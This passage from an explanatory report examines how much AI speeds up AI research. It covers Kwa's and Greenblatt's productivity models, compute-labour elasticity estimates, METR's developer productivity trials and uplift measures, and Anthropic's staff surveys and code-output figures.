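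However, Kwa's assumption that AI helps only with code lowers the Cobb-Douglas estimate. If AI also made the other half of the work 1.3 times faster, the estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.2. After weighing all this, Kwa gives a central estimate of about 2.5.

Kwa makes a good case that an uplift above 2 is plausible, but a weaker case that an uplift below 2 is unlikely. Correcting for wordiness alone brings the estimate down to about 2, and nobody outside Anthropic can check how much of the code was worth writing.

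### Adding computing power

Kwa's adjustment for compute is another Cobb-Douglas function, this time for labour and experimental compute:

research speedup = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45

In this model, with compute fixed, an uplift of 2.83 produces the research speedup of 1.77 given earlier, and doubling the speed of research requires an uplift of about 3.5.

The exponents are Greenblatt's judgement, not measurements, and Greenblatt also considers a labour exponent of 0.3 or 0.7 somewhat plausible. Greenblatt explains them in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Mythos is an Anthropic model).

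Greenblatt, unlike Kwa, also adjusts for the part of AI progress that doesn't come from algorithms. The formula covers only progress in algorithms, which Greenblatt thinks makes up about two-thirds of AI progress. The remaining third comes from training models with more compute, and in this calculation more productive researchers don't speed that up. An uplift of 2.83 would then make AI progress as a whole only about 1.5 times as fast (⅔ × 1.77 + ⅓).

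| Labour exponent | Algorithmic progress at an uplift of 2.83 | All AI progress at an uplift of 2.83 | Uplift needed to double algorithmic progress | Uplift needed to double all AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 times as fast | 1.2 times as fast | 10 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.8 times as fast | 1.5 times as fast | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 times as fast | 1.7 times as fast | 2.7 | 3.7 |

Anthropic's safety threshold counts growth in training compute as part of AI progress, so a company with an uplift of 3.5 would be further from the threshold than Kwa's figure suggests. On Greenblatt's central numbers, the company would need an uplift of 5.3 to reach it.

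Other estimates of the required uplift are higher. Greenblatt reads the AI Futures Project's model as requiring an uplift of about 8. Anthropic estimated in April 2026 that AI would have to raise productivity roughly ten times as much as it did then. Its staff had reported a fourfold gain, so taken literally this means an uplift of 40. Greenblatt is very sceptical, since the formula gives a requirement of 40 only if the labour exponent is about 0.25, which is below even Greenblatt's low case. Anthropic may instead have meant that its survey answers exaggerate the true uplift.

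Compute is also growing, which makes research faster whether or not AI helps. Kwa calculates that a company with eight times as much compute and an uplift of 3.5 would put 5.1 times as much effective effort into research, with AI contributing only a factor of two. Some of the extra effort would be needed because new ideas get harder to find.

### Can more labour make up for scarce compute?

Greenblatt and Kwa use a Cobb-Douglas function, so they assume that the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to salaries in that period, so Whitfill and Wu could examine how much the companies increased their compute per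 employee in response.

The two models gave very different estimates of how easily labour and compute can replace each other. In the main model, each 1% fall in the price of compute relative to wages went with about 2.6% more compute per employee. This elasticity of 2.58 means that they replace each other easily. The other model is based on how many experiments near the size of the largest models a company could afford. Chips got cheaper, but the largest models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive. The elasticity in this model was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

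The data are too weak to decide between the models. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of its training compute. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they admit it could make the second estimate badly wrong. They also had to guess some wages and which chips the companies used. The first estimate depends on how they calculated the price of compute. A different method lowered the estimate from 2.58, which implies substitutes, to 0.89, which is just inside the range for complements.

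The disagreement has little effect on estimates of today's speedup unless the elasticity is close to zero. The table below applies the CES formula to labour and compute, with compute fixed and both inputs equally important at the start.

| Elasticity between labour and compute | Research speedup at an uplift of 2.83 | Research speedup at an uplift of 30 | Highest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
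| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 1.6 | 3.2 | about 6 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 5.5 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 1.8 | 11.7 | no limit |

Elasticities from 0.5 to 2.58 give speedups of 1.5 to 1.8 at an uplift of 2.83, but 1.9 to 11.7 at an uplift of 30, which might be possible if AI did most of the research. Two forecasters could therefore agree about how much AI helps now and still disagree about whether full automation would make progress much faster.

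*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* reports that Epoch AI used a value equivalent to an elasticity of 0.71, which caps research at about six times its present speed. Other estimates by economists correspond to elasticities between about 0.45 and 0.87, which put the cap between about 2 and 100 times the present speed.

There is good reason to distrust these caps, because they depend on how scarce labour is to begin with, which nobody knows very precisely. If a company had today's chips but only one slow researcher, the same formula and numbers would imply that no amount of extra labour could make its research more than six times faster. But real companies with the same chips and thousands of researchers are surely far more than six times faster than the one-researcher company would be.

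Greenblatt and Lifland make a related argument in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. If a company with fewer and slower researchers but the same compute would make much less progress, then one with many fast automated researchers should make much more. The argument is suggestive, but the effects need not be symmetrical. With an elasticity of 0.5, cutting labour to a tenth would slow research to 18% of its present pace, while ten times as much labour would less than double it.

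The underlying question is whether useful experiments have to get bigger as the largest models do. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence mixed. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works in a huge model, but they can already extrapolate some results from very small ones. If AI became better at such extrapolation, a company could learn more from the same chips.

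Cunningham and colleagues also judge the 2025 estimates inconclusive. They cite research finding that algorithms for the first stage of training have improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 at small scale. If some of the best ideas help only in large models, researchers need a lot of compute to test them, which makes compute more of a bottleneck.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), which Whitfill co-wrote, makes the extreme assumption that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. Under that assumption, even making researchers a hundred times more productive would not speed up research at all. The paper makes this assumption partly to keep the model simple, so the result is not evidence that labour has no effect.

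Spending data offer another way to estimate the labour exponent. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company divides its budget between labour and compute as productively as possible, each input's exponent equals its share of spending. They cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went on researchers' pay. With a labour exponent of one-third, an uplift of 2.83 would speed up research by a factor of only 1.4, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of 8. But the cost estimate doesn't cover all of a company's research spending, and companies may not divide their budgets in the most productive way.

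AI labour also uses compute. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If agents take chips away from experiments, it is wrong to raise labour in the formula while holding compute fixed. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much companies spend running AI for research.

### Which numbers are measured?

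Only one number in the chain from code to AI progress comes directly from a company's records.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in code per contributor | 8 times | Anthropic's count of merged lines |
| Value of the new code | Same as the old, or lower in the mixed-code model | Assumption |
| Share of time spent coding before AI | 50% | Opinions Kwa collected informally |
| Elasticity between coding and other work | 0.5 to 2 | Assumption, though the rise in code makes very low values unlikely |
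| AI's help with other work | None | Deliberately cautious assumption |
| Labour exponent | 0.55, or 0.3 to 0.7 | Greenblatt's judgement |
| Elasticity between labour and compute | 1 | Assumption; estimates range from about 0 to 2.6 |
| Algorithms' share of AI progress | Two-thirds | Greenblatt's judgement |

Another approach is to ignore the inputs and check whether discoveries are coming faster. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examines the records set in public contests to train two kinds of small AI model as efficiently as possible. AI has contributed to some of the records, but METR found no clear acceleration in either series, which it calls "somewhat of a puzzle". These models need little compute, so a shortage of chips is very unlikely to be the reason. But far fewer people work on these contests than at a large AI company, so the results may be weak evidence about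 progress inside one.

AI companies could replace some of the guesses fairly easily. Anthropic could ask its researchers what share of their time they spent coding before AI and what share they spend now. Kwa's model implies an elasticity of about 0.5 if coding fell from half their time to 17%, and about 2 if it rose from half to 83%.

The most reliable test for compute would be to give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and chips, but Cunningham and colleagues expect this to be expensive. They suggest asking managers how much progress they would make, compared with now, if they had twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both. If Greenblatt's exponents are right and extra researchers are as useful as faster ones, the answers should be about 1.5, 1.4 and 2 times as much, respectively. If the elasticity is close to zero, doubling only researchers or only compute should add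 almost no progress.

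## What have experiments on AI-assisted work measured?

Most of the numbers in forecasts of the research speedup are guesses, but experiments can directly measure one of them: how much faster people finish a task when they are allowed to use AI. METR has run two such trials with software developers. In the first, AI made the developers slower. In the second, so many developers avoided working without AI that METR doesn't trust the result.

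### Slower with AI in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 programmers between February and June 2025. They were regular contributors to large open-source projects, which averaged more than a million lines of code, and had worked on them for an average of five years. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, a simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer was allowed to use generative AI. When it was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none, and most chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

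The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours on average, and tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The developers in this trial defined their tasks before random assignment, which matters because many other studies count lines of code or finished pieces of work. AI can raise both counts without anyone getting more done, by writing wordier code or encouraging people to split their work into smaller pieces. In this trial, developers with AI wrote 47% more lines for each hour they had expected a task to take, so an employer who counted lines would have concluded that AI helped a great deal.

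Screen recordings show that, with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait for answers and check them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: the developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about the code. The evidence for any single cause is tentative because the trial was too small to test them separately.

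The developers were fairly good at judging which tasks would take long, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they misjudged the effect of AI. This is a reason to be suspicious of estimates by staff at AI companies of how much AI increases their own productivity.

The 19% is a poor guide to other settings. Its confidence interval, 2% to 39%, covers only the uncertainty within this one trial. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates that if the results of repeat trials varied as much as those of medical and economic trials do, they could plausibly range from 55% less time to 193% more, even with the same AI. Becker and colleagues also warn that developers might gain a lot from AI on new projects or in unfamiliar code. A researcher trying out a new idea in a few hundred lines of fresh code is in that position, while an engineer who maintains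 a company's training infrastructure is closer to the people in the trial.

The trial also used a small unit of analysis. Becker and colleagues asked developers for tasks of at most two hours and had them break up anything longer. The measured time included making changes that reviewers asked for, but mostly excluded deciding what to build and coordinating with colleagues.

### Why METR distrusts its second trial

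METR started a new trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) reports the results.

| Trial and group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
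| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, and METR (2026) calls the data "only very weak evidence" for how much the speedup has grown. At face value, the returning developers went from clearly slowed down to probably sped up, while the new ones gained almost nothing.

The main problem is that developers had become reluctant to work without AI. More of them refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without it. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably added to the refusals. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take the developer 20. Some were also less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of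 those tasks.

Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI cuts the time by 10% on six of them and by 80% on the other four, so the total falls from 20 hours to 12.4, or by 38%. If the developer keeps three of those four tasks out of the trial, the total for the remaining seven falls from 14 hours to 11.2, or by only 20%. Even with honest reporting and fair random assignment, the trial would miss nearly half of the effect.

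*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) tries to estimate what METR missed. AI cut the time per task by about 6% across the whole sample, by 12% on tasks where developers had expected to save at least an hour, and by 25% for the developer it helped most. If half of all the work was missing, and it resembled the cases where AI helped most, the true reduction would be about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a large effect, but the true reduction could still be larger, because the missing tasks may be unlike any that developers submitted, as with the one that would take two hours with AI instead of 20.

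Parallel agents caused a different measurement problem. Developers told METR that they found it hard to say how long a task had taken when they worked on something else while an agent ran. Suppose a developer gives an agent a bug that would take two hours to fix by hand, and gets the fix two hours later after giving it 20 minutes of attention. AI saved no time from start to finish, but it made the task six times faster if only the developer's attention is counted. There may be no right answer, because the idea of time spent on a task depends on people doing one task at a time.

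Trials that assign tasks one at a time may also miss much of the benefit of agents. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) examined 5,305 sessions in which seven METR staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same successful output. These estimates were 1.5 to 13 times as long as the staff had spent. The person with the highest ratio ran at least 2.3 agents at once on average, while nobody else averaged more than about 1.5. With only seven people, this link between running more agents and saving more time could be a coincidence. METR treats the ratios as a soft upper bound on its staff's productivity gains, for reasons related to which tasks people choose.

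### Ways around the problem

METR has listed six other ways to measure productivity. Three don't require anyone to work without AI: observing how developers use it, asking them better questions, and testing what agents can do alone. The other three are experiments. METR could run shorter trials and pay participants more, but this is expensive. It could have each person use AI for every task or for none, which would prevent them from withholding particular tasks but would drive away even more AI enthusiasts and make the results less precise. Or it could give everyone the same task, which would remove the choice of task but make the work less realistic.

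The forum post *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a cheap version of the fixed task. Someone estimates how long a job would take without AI, such as 80 hours for a simple JavaScript interpreter, and then an engineer does it with the latest agent. Testing each new model on fifty jobs that average an hour each with AI would cost roughly $10,000. The method's weakness is that the time without AI is only an estimate. If the interpreter would really take 40 hours without AI, the measured speedup is twice the true one.

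METR's November 2026 pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), offers a neater solution. It randomly gave participants one of two AI models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the more recent Claude Fable 5, and eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, which is a real AI engineering task. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, making it 1.8 times as fast. Participants didn't have to give up AI and couldn't choose an easier task, and counting only their active time avoids the question of how to count hours when an agent works alone.

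The pilot measures the gain from one model to another, though, not the gain from having AI at all. METR could chain several such comparisons, but the errors would multiply. Three successive gains of 1.8 times make a total of 5.8, but if the true gain at each step were 1.5, the total would be only 3.4. Working on a single script with a clear score is also among the research tasks least like choosing a good question.

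### Experiments on people, teams and whole projects

A few experiments in 2026 used larger units than a two-hour task. The most informative, Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), randomised people. In March, Anthropic recruited social scientists who did not yet use coding agents and gave 400 of them two months of free access to Claude Code, then followed them and a control group for six months. The researchers with access started 14% more empirical projects but did not submit or post more papers.

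Six months is a short time to produce a social science paper, so the extra papers may not be finished yet. The extra projects may also be stalling at a later stage, such as when researchers write up the results or find that the idea does not work. The data can't yet show which explanation is right. Both groups in the experiment also used AI. For example, 42% of the people who were offered Claude Code used AI for data analysis, compared with 35% of the control group. Many of the 400 barely changed how they worked, so the effect on those who did may be well above 14%.

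A much larger, non-randomised study found a similar gap between the beginning and the end of a workflow. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records of 300 million work events at 718 companies to compare early adopters of AI tools with companies that adopted them late or not at all.

| Measure of output | Effect of adopting coding agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +30% |
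| Saved changes to code | +20% |
| Code submitted for review | +23% |
| Finished work items | No significant increase |
| Finished projects or features | No significant increase |

Chen and Stratton could rule out a rise in finished output of more than 12%. They found no sign that the items had become bigger, which could have hidden a real increase. They did find a queue at code review, where reviewers took longer, left more comments and sent code back more often. Anthropic had the same bottleneck when its staff began producing more code with AI.

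The result assumes that early and late adopters would otherwise have followed similar trends. The data end in March 2026, and a company counts as an adopter even if many of its engineers don't use the tools. Even so, the study is strong evidence against treating a rise in code as a rise in finished software. The gains shrink as the unit of work grows, as one would expect if some steps in the workflow had not sped up.

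There is less evidence on teams. In September 2025, METR helped organise a weekend contest in San Francisco that randomly assigned 37 teams of programmers to work with or without AI. According to The Decoder's *"Man vs. Machine" hackathon split teams into human and AI-assisted*, three teams of each kind reached the final, and a team with AI won. These results are compatible with almost any effect of moderate size. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) cites a field experiment at Procter & Gamble in which individuals with AI did as well on innovation tasks as teams without it. This suggests that AI can replace some of what a colleague contributes, an effect that no trial of one person's tasks would detect.

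Two other designs take whole papers as the unit. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), five evaluators made 50 attempts to reproduce results from 20 published papers. The researchers randomly assigned each paper to at least one evaluator working by hand and at least one other working with an agent. This addresses a basic difficulty of METR's trials, in which each task is done only one way. But all five evaluators had co-written the study, and reproducing a result is easier to define than finding a new one. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) randomly offered AI feedback to researchers with new manuscripts and tracked their revisions. It tests one handover in the workflow, when a draft goes to a colleague for criticism.

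Using AI to finish one task faster may also make people slower on later ones, an effect that timing each task separately would miss. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), a randomised trial with 52 developers, found that those who had AI help understood the material less well afterwards, unless they had used the AI for explanations instead of handing the work over to it. Owen's interviewees had the same worry about researchers who no longer write their own code.

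None of these experiments covers a team building frontier AI. An AI company could run such an experiment by giving randomly chosen projects more agents than others, but it would struggle to get a precise answer because it has few large projects and its tools change quickly.

### Three measures of uplift

Suppose all these practical problems went away, and we knew exactly how long every task takes with and without AI. We would still have to decide which tasks to count, because people change what they do once AI makes some of it cheap. METR therefore distinguishes three measures:

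- *Uplift on old tasks* is how many times longer the tasks of a typical day before AI would take without AI than with it.
- *Uplift on new tasks* is the same ratio for the tasks of a typical day now that AI is available.
- *Value uplift* is how many times more valuable a day's output has become.

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, show that under certain conditions the three always come in the same order:

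uplift on old tasks ≤ value uplift ≤ uplift on new tasks

A hypothetical software engineer works eight hours a day. Before AI, writing a document or making a code change takes an hour, and the engineer does four of each. AI then halves the time for a code change but doesn't speed up writing documents. The engineer still spends half the day on each kind of work, and so produces four documents and eight code changes.

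With AI, the old day's work would take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI instead of eight, an uplift of 50%. METR measures value with a Cobb-Douglas function, the square root of the product of documents and code changes. By this measure, value rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 41%.

In a stronger version of the example, a code change used to take five hours and now takes one.

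| | Code twice as fast | Code five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| A day's work before AI | 4 documents, 4 code changes | 4 documents, 0.8 code changes |
| A day's work with AI | 4 documents, 8 code changes | 4 documents, 4 code changes |
| Uplift on old tasks | 33% | 67% |
| Value uplift | 41% | 124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | 50% | 200% |

The measures differ more when the change in speed is larger. If coding becomes five times as fast, two observers could truthfully report gains of 67% and 200% for the same engineer on the same day.

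Value uplift is at least as large as uplift on old tasks. In the first version, an engineer who kept the old mix of work could do a third more of everything with AI, raising value by a third, and choosing a better mix can only add to that. Value uplift also has an upper limit. Without AI, the engineer could have done two-thirds of the new day's work in eight hours but chose a different mix, so the old day must have been worth at least two-thirds of the new one. The new day is therefore worth at most 1.5 times the old.

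### When the order breaks down

Both halves of the argument hold only if doing twice as much of everything is worth exactly twice as much. People must also choose the mix of work that produces the most value, which requires them to know how much AI helps with each kind of work. METR's early-2025 trial suggests that they may not know this.

Suppose a document and a code change are equally valuable and each takes an hour without AI. With AI, a code change takes 1.19 hours, but an engineer wrongly believes that AI makes coding faster. The engineer therefore cuts the time spent on documents from four hours a day to two and spends the other six coding. Daily output falls from eight items to about seven, so value drops by 12%. The old mix of work would have taken 8.8 hours instead of eight, so uplift on old tasks shows a drop of only 9%. Value uplift is now lower than uplift on old tasks, although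 it is supposed to be at least as high.

METR gives other reasons why the order can fail. People may spend time on AI tools today to be faster next year. They may also do what they enjoy, or what their manager notices, instead of what is most valuable. All of this surely happens at AI companies, where staff have good reason to experiment with new models. The order is therefore only a sensible default, and it is most reliable for people who have used the same tools long enough to know what those tools do well.

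### Cadillac tasks and what the studies measure

Uplift on new tasks is most misleading for Cadillac tasks, which people take on only because AI has made them quick. Cunningham and Whitfill describe such a task with an L-shaped demand curve, where people want almost none of it when it takes many hours but a lot once it takes almost no time. One of the two had never found building personal apps worth the effort with earlier tools, but began doing it when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app on the first attempt.

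Suppose an app that would have taken 300 hours to build by hand takes three with AI. Measured as uplift on new tasks, this is a hundredfold gain. But the person did not build it when it would have taken 300 hours, so it must have been worth less than 300 hours of other work, and possibly not much more than three. Cunningham and Whitfill suspect that such tasks are common. They may help explain why workers report feeling two to ten times as productive while national statistics show only modest growth.

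METR's staff also use AI for work they would not otherwise do. METR checked eight pieces of finished code from one staff member, and about half were work that this person would not have done without AI. That work accounted for 47% of the time that all eight would have taken by hand. METR therefore regards time savings of up to 13 times as an upper bound. The transcripts contain only new tasks for which people chose to use AI.

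Epoch AI has a similar measure for 41 contributors to OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent whose code is public. In the third quarter of 2025, contributors produced code that would have taken an engineer at least 24 hours without AI on less than 1% of their working days. By the second quarter of 2026, that share had risen to 8%. Epoch AI warns that this measure overstates the real gain, because nobody would have spent 24 hours on some of that code.

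METR's early-2025 trial came closer to measuring uplift on old tasks. Developers chose tasks from their projects' ordinary backlogs before they knew whether they could use AI, and at that time AI had changed their work less. By late 2025, some developers told METR that agents had changed which tasks they attempted, while others were withholding those tasks from the trial. The second trial therefore measured an unknown mixture of uplift on old and new tasks.

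Forecasters of AI research care most about the increase in value, which neither kind of study measures. If the order holds, a trial on old tasks gives a lower limit and a study of transcripts gives an upper limit. For METR's technical staff, perhaps the group closest to AI researchers, the upper limit ranges from 1.5 to 13. Researchers can also ask people about value directly. In METR's survey, the typical respondent reported a threefold gain in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times the value.

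### Anthropic's estimate for the whole economy

Anthropic has used task speedups to estimate how much AI could raise productivity across the United States. It had Claude read 100,000 conversations from its chatbot service and estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how much time people had saved. The tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average, and Claude estimated that people had saved 80% of that time, a fivefold speedup. Anthropic matched the conversations to tasks in O\*NET, weighted these by working time and wages, and calculated that universal use of its 2025 models would raise labour productivity by 1.8% a year for ten years.

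METR reduces the calculation to one line. People regularly used Claude for about 11% of O\*NET tasks, weighted by wages, so the total gain is:

0.11 × ln 5 ≈ 0.17 to 0.18, or roughly 17%

The formula comes from Hulten's theorem, a standard shortcut for adding up many small improvements. It weights each task by the time it took before AI and assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, which means people spend as much time on each kind of task as before. If people instead did tasks in the same proportions as before, the same inputs would give a gain of only about 10%.

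METR thinks 17% is probably too high, even though the weights come from old tasks, which might be expected to make it too low. Its reason is that an O\*NET task is a category containing many different pieces of work. The 80% saving applies to the pieces that people bring to Claude, but Anthropic's method applies it to the whole category.

One category is preparing invoices, reports, memos and other documents. Suppose an office worker spends ten hours a week on this, nine on documents that require knowing the clients and one on routine memos. AI doesn't help with the first kind but makes the memos five times faster to write. The worker still spends an hour a week on memos and now writes five times as many.

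To an outside observer, this looks the same as a fivefold improvement, because the category still takes ten hours a week, as the formula assumes, and every memo in Claude's records took a fifth of the usual time. But the work that used to fill those ten hours would still take 9.2, a gain of 9% instead of 400%, and the extra memos may be worth very little. If only a tenth of the time in every category could be sped up this way, the gain for the whole economy would be 1.8% in total instead of 17%. METR's point is that a speedup of any size in the records can come with almost no gain in value if people shift their time within each category towards the work that AI speeds up.

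Nobody knows how much of this switching happens, so the argument does not establish that the true figure is close to 1.8%. Some of Anthropic's other simplifications lower the estimate. It counted no gain for tasks missing from its sample and assumed that AI would not improve for ten years. On the other hand, it could not see the time people spend checking and correcting Claude's work after a conversation ends, and it notes that randomised trials have usually found smaller savings than 80%. Errors in Claude's time estimates are a lesser concern, because on 1,000 software tasks with known durations, its estimates were only slightly less accurate than the developers' own.

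The same mistake is easy to make with a category of AI research such as "writing code for experiments". If AI makes throwaway charts ten times faster and researchers respond by making ten times as many, a log of their AI use will show a tenfold speedup on coding, even if the code for large training runs takes as long as ever. A finer list of tasks reduces this problem but can't remove it, because every entry still contains easier and harder cases. The remedy is to time a random sample of the work in each category, including work nobody would think of giving to AI, and to do some of it without AI for comparison. METR's trial used roughly this design, but its developers no longer wanted to take part.

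## What do staff surveys and company records show?

When researchers cannot get people to work without AI, they can still ask them how much it helps or study records of their use. Surveys and records also cover people who build frontier AI, which none of the trials did. But they don't include anyone doing the same work without AI, so someone has to estimate how that work would have gone.

### What technical workers report

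Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent said AI made their tasks three times faster. The median gain in value was smaller, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR asked.

METR defined value as whatever "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable" and asked about it in three ways:

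- *Time.* How many months would you have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- *Copies.* If your team had to replace you with people just like you but without AI, how many would it have to hire?
- *Fraction.* What fraction of the value would you have produced without AI?

METR found a meaningful discrepancy between answers to the time question and the fraction question, even though somebody who answers "two months" to the first should answer "half" to the second. METR also expected the copies question to produce higher numbers than the time question, because it is hard to split one person's work among several people, but the answers did not clearly show this. Respondents probably had only a rough idea of how much AI helps them.

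METR was surprised that the gap between speed and value was not larger. A researcher might spend four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to make a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI helps with nothing else, the week's tasks would have taken 3.9 times as long without it, but the website may have added almost nothing to the research.

METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. The median answer was 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and 2.5 for March 2027, so respondents expected a smaller rise in the coming year than in the past one.

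The survey's figure of 1.3 for 2025 is a reason to doubt its results. In METR's trial that spring, developers believed that AI had made them about 1.25 times as fast when it had actually slowed them down. The survey's respondents were different people with different work, but their figure is close to what those developers believed and far from what METR measured. If people still overestimated AI by the same factor (about 1.5), the true gain in value in 2026 would be between 0.9 and 1.3. The tools are much better now and the error may well have shrunk, but there is no way to check this from the survey.

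The sample is also weak. METR found people through GitHub (a site where programmers share code), academic directories, X and its own staff's contacts. Only about 2% of those it emailed took part, and they may have unusual views about AI. METR removed 10 responses with many inconsistent or impossible answers, but about two-thirds of all respondents showed at least one of its warning signs. The most common problem was a breakdown of working time that added up to 150% or more.

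METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR weakly favours the explanation that its staff know about METR's trial and have corrected for overconfidence. They may also have overcorrected, or do work that AI helps with less. Staff may also have been much more likely than strangers to answer the survey, which would make their results depend less on who chose to take part.

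METR looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect the published work of two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains. Two others described results that did not match METR's sense of what agents can do. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR suspects that they increased speed or quantity rather than value. METR had too little information about the remaining two.

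### Four figures from Anthropic

Anthropic has published a figure for each of several units, and at first sight they do not fit together.

| Figure | What it measures | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More than 80% | Share of merged code that Claude wrote, May 2026 | Code records |
| 8 times | Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | Code records |
| About 4 times | Output per person in research teams, March 2026 | Poll of 130 employees |
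| Below 2 times | Pace of AI progress, April 2026 | Calculation based partly on a staff survey |

The 80% is Claude's share of the merged lines, so it doesn't show how much total output has changed. Suppose an engineer used to merge 100 lines a day. If the engineer still merges 100 lines and Claude writes 80 of them, output has not changed. If the engineer now merges 800 lines and Claude writes 640, Claude's share is still 80%, but output is eight times as high.

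In the second case, 160 lines did not come from Claude, more than the engineer used to write in total. Engineers are unlikely to type more code than they did in 2024, so Claude's true share is probably well above 80%. Anthropic says its figure is conservative because its records miss some of Claude's code and the remainder includes code that other software generated. Its leaders put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. The share is already so close to 100% that it can't rise much further, however much Claude improves.

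Output rose less than the amount of code, partly because coding is only one part of research. Some of the new code also does work that nobody would have done before. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic probably would not have paid someone to spend four years on them.

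The fourfold gain is probably still an overestimate. When Anthropic ran the poll, code output per person was about 5.8 times its old level. Kwa's simplest method of inferring uplift from code output would give an uplift of 2.4, so AI would also have had to make the rest of the work nearly three times as productive for the overall gain to reach 4. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower than 4.

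Anthropic's question may have contributed to the high answers. It covered output on the kinds of projects that people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude projects that exist only because of AI, but not extra charts and tools within an ordinary project. METR guesses that respondents to Anthropic's surveys estimate how long their present tasks would have taken without AI, and this measure usually gives the largest uplift.

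According to Redwood Research, a literal fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would be equally well off with no AI if its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour. If that were true, Greenblatt would expect powerful AI to arrive much sooner.

Even if the true gain were 4, the pace of progress might not have doubled, because progress also depends on compute. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the document reporting its tests of the model), Anthropic estimates that a doubling would take roughly ten times the reported uplift. On that estimate, if progress grows as a fixed power of uplift, as in Kwa's formula, an uplift of 4 would make progress only about 1.3 times as fast. Greenblatt's central assumptions, which give labour more weight, would make it about 1.8 times as fast, so all four of Anthropic's figures can be true in either case.

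Anthropic also investigated why its models had started to improve faster. Around the time of Mythos Preview, their combined score on many benchmarks was rising between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on when the new trend is assumed to begin. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research without significant help from AI.

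Anthropic also followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. The contributions were real but smaller than they first seemed, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. This follow-up is better evidence than a staff poll because someone checked what had happened. But Anthropic keeps the details of the advances secret, and researchers may tend to credit themselves rather than their tools.

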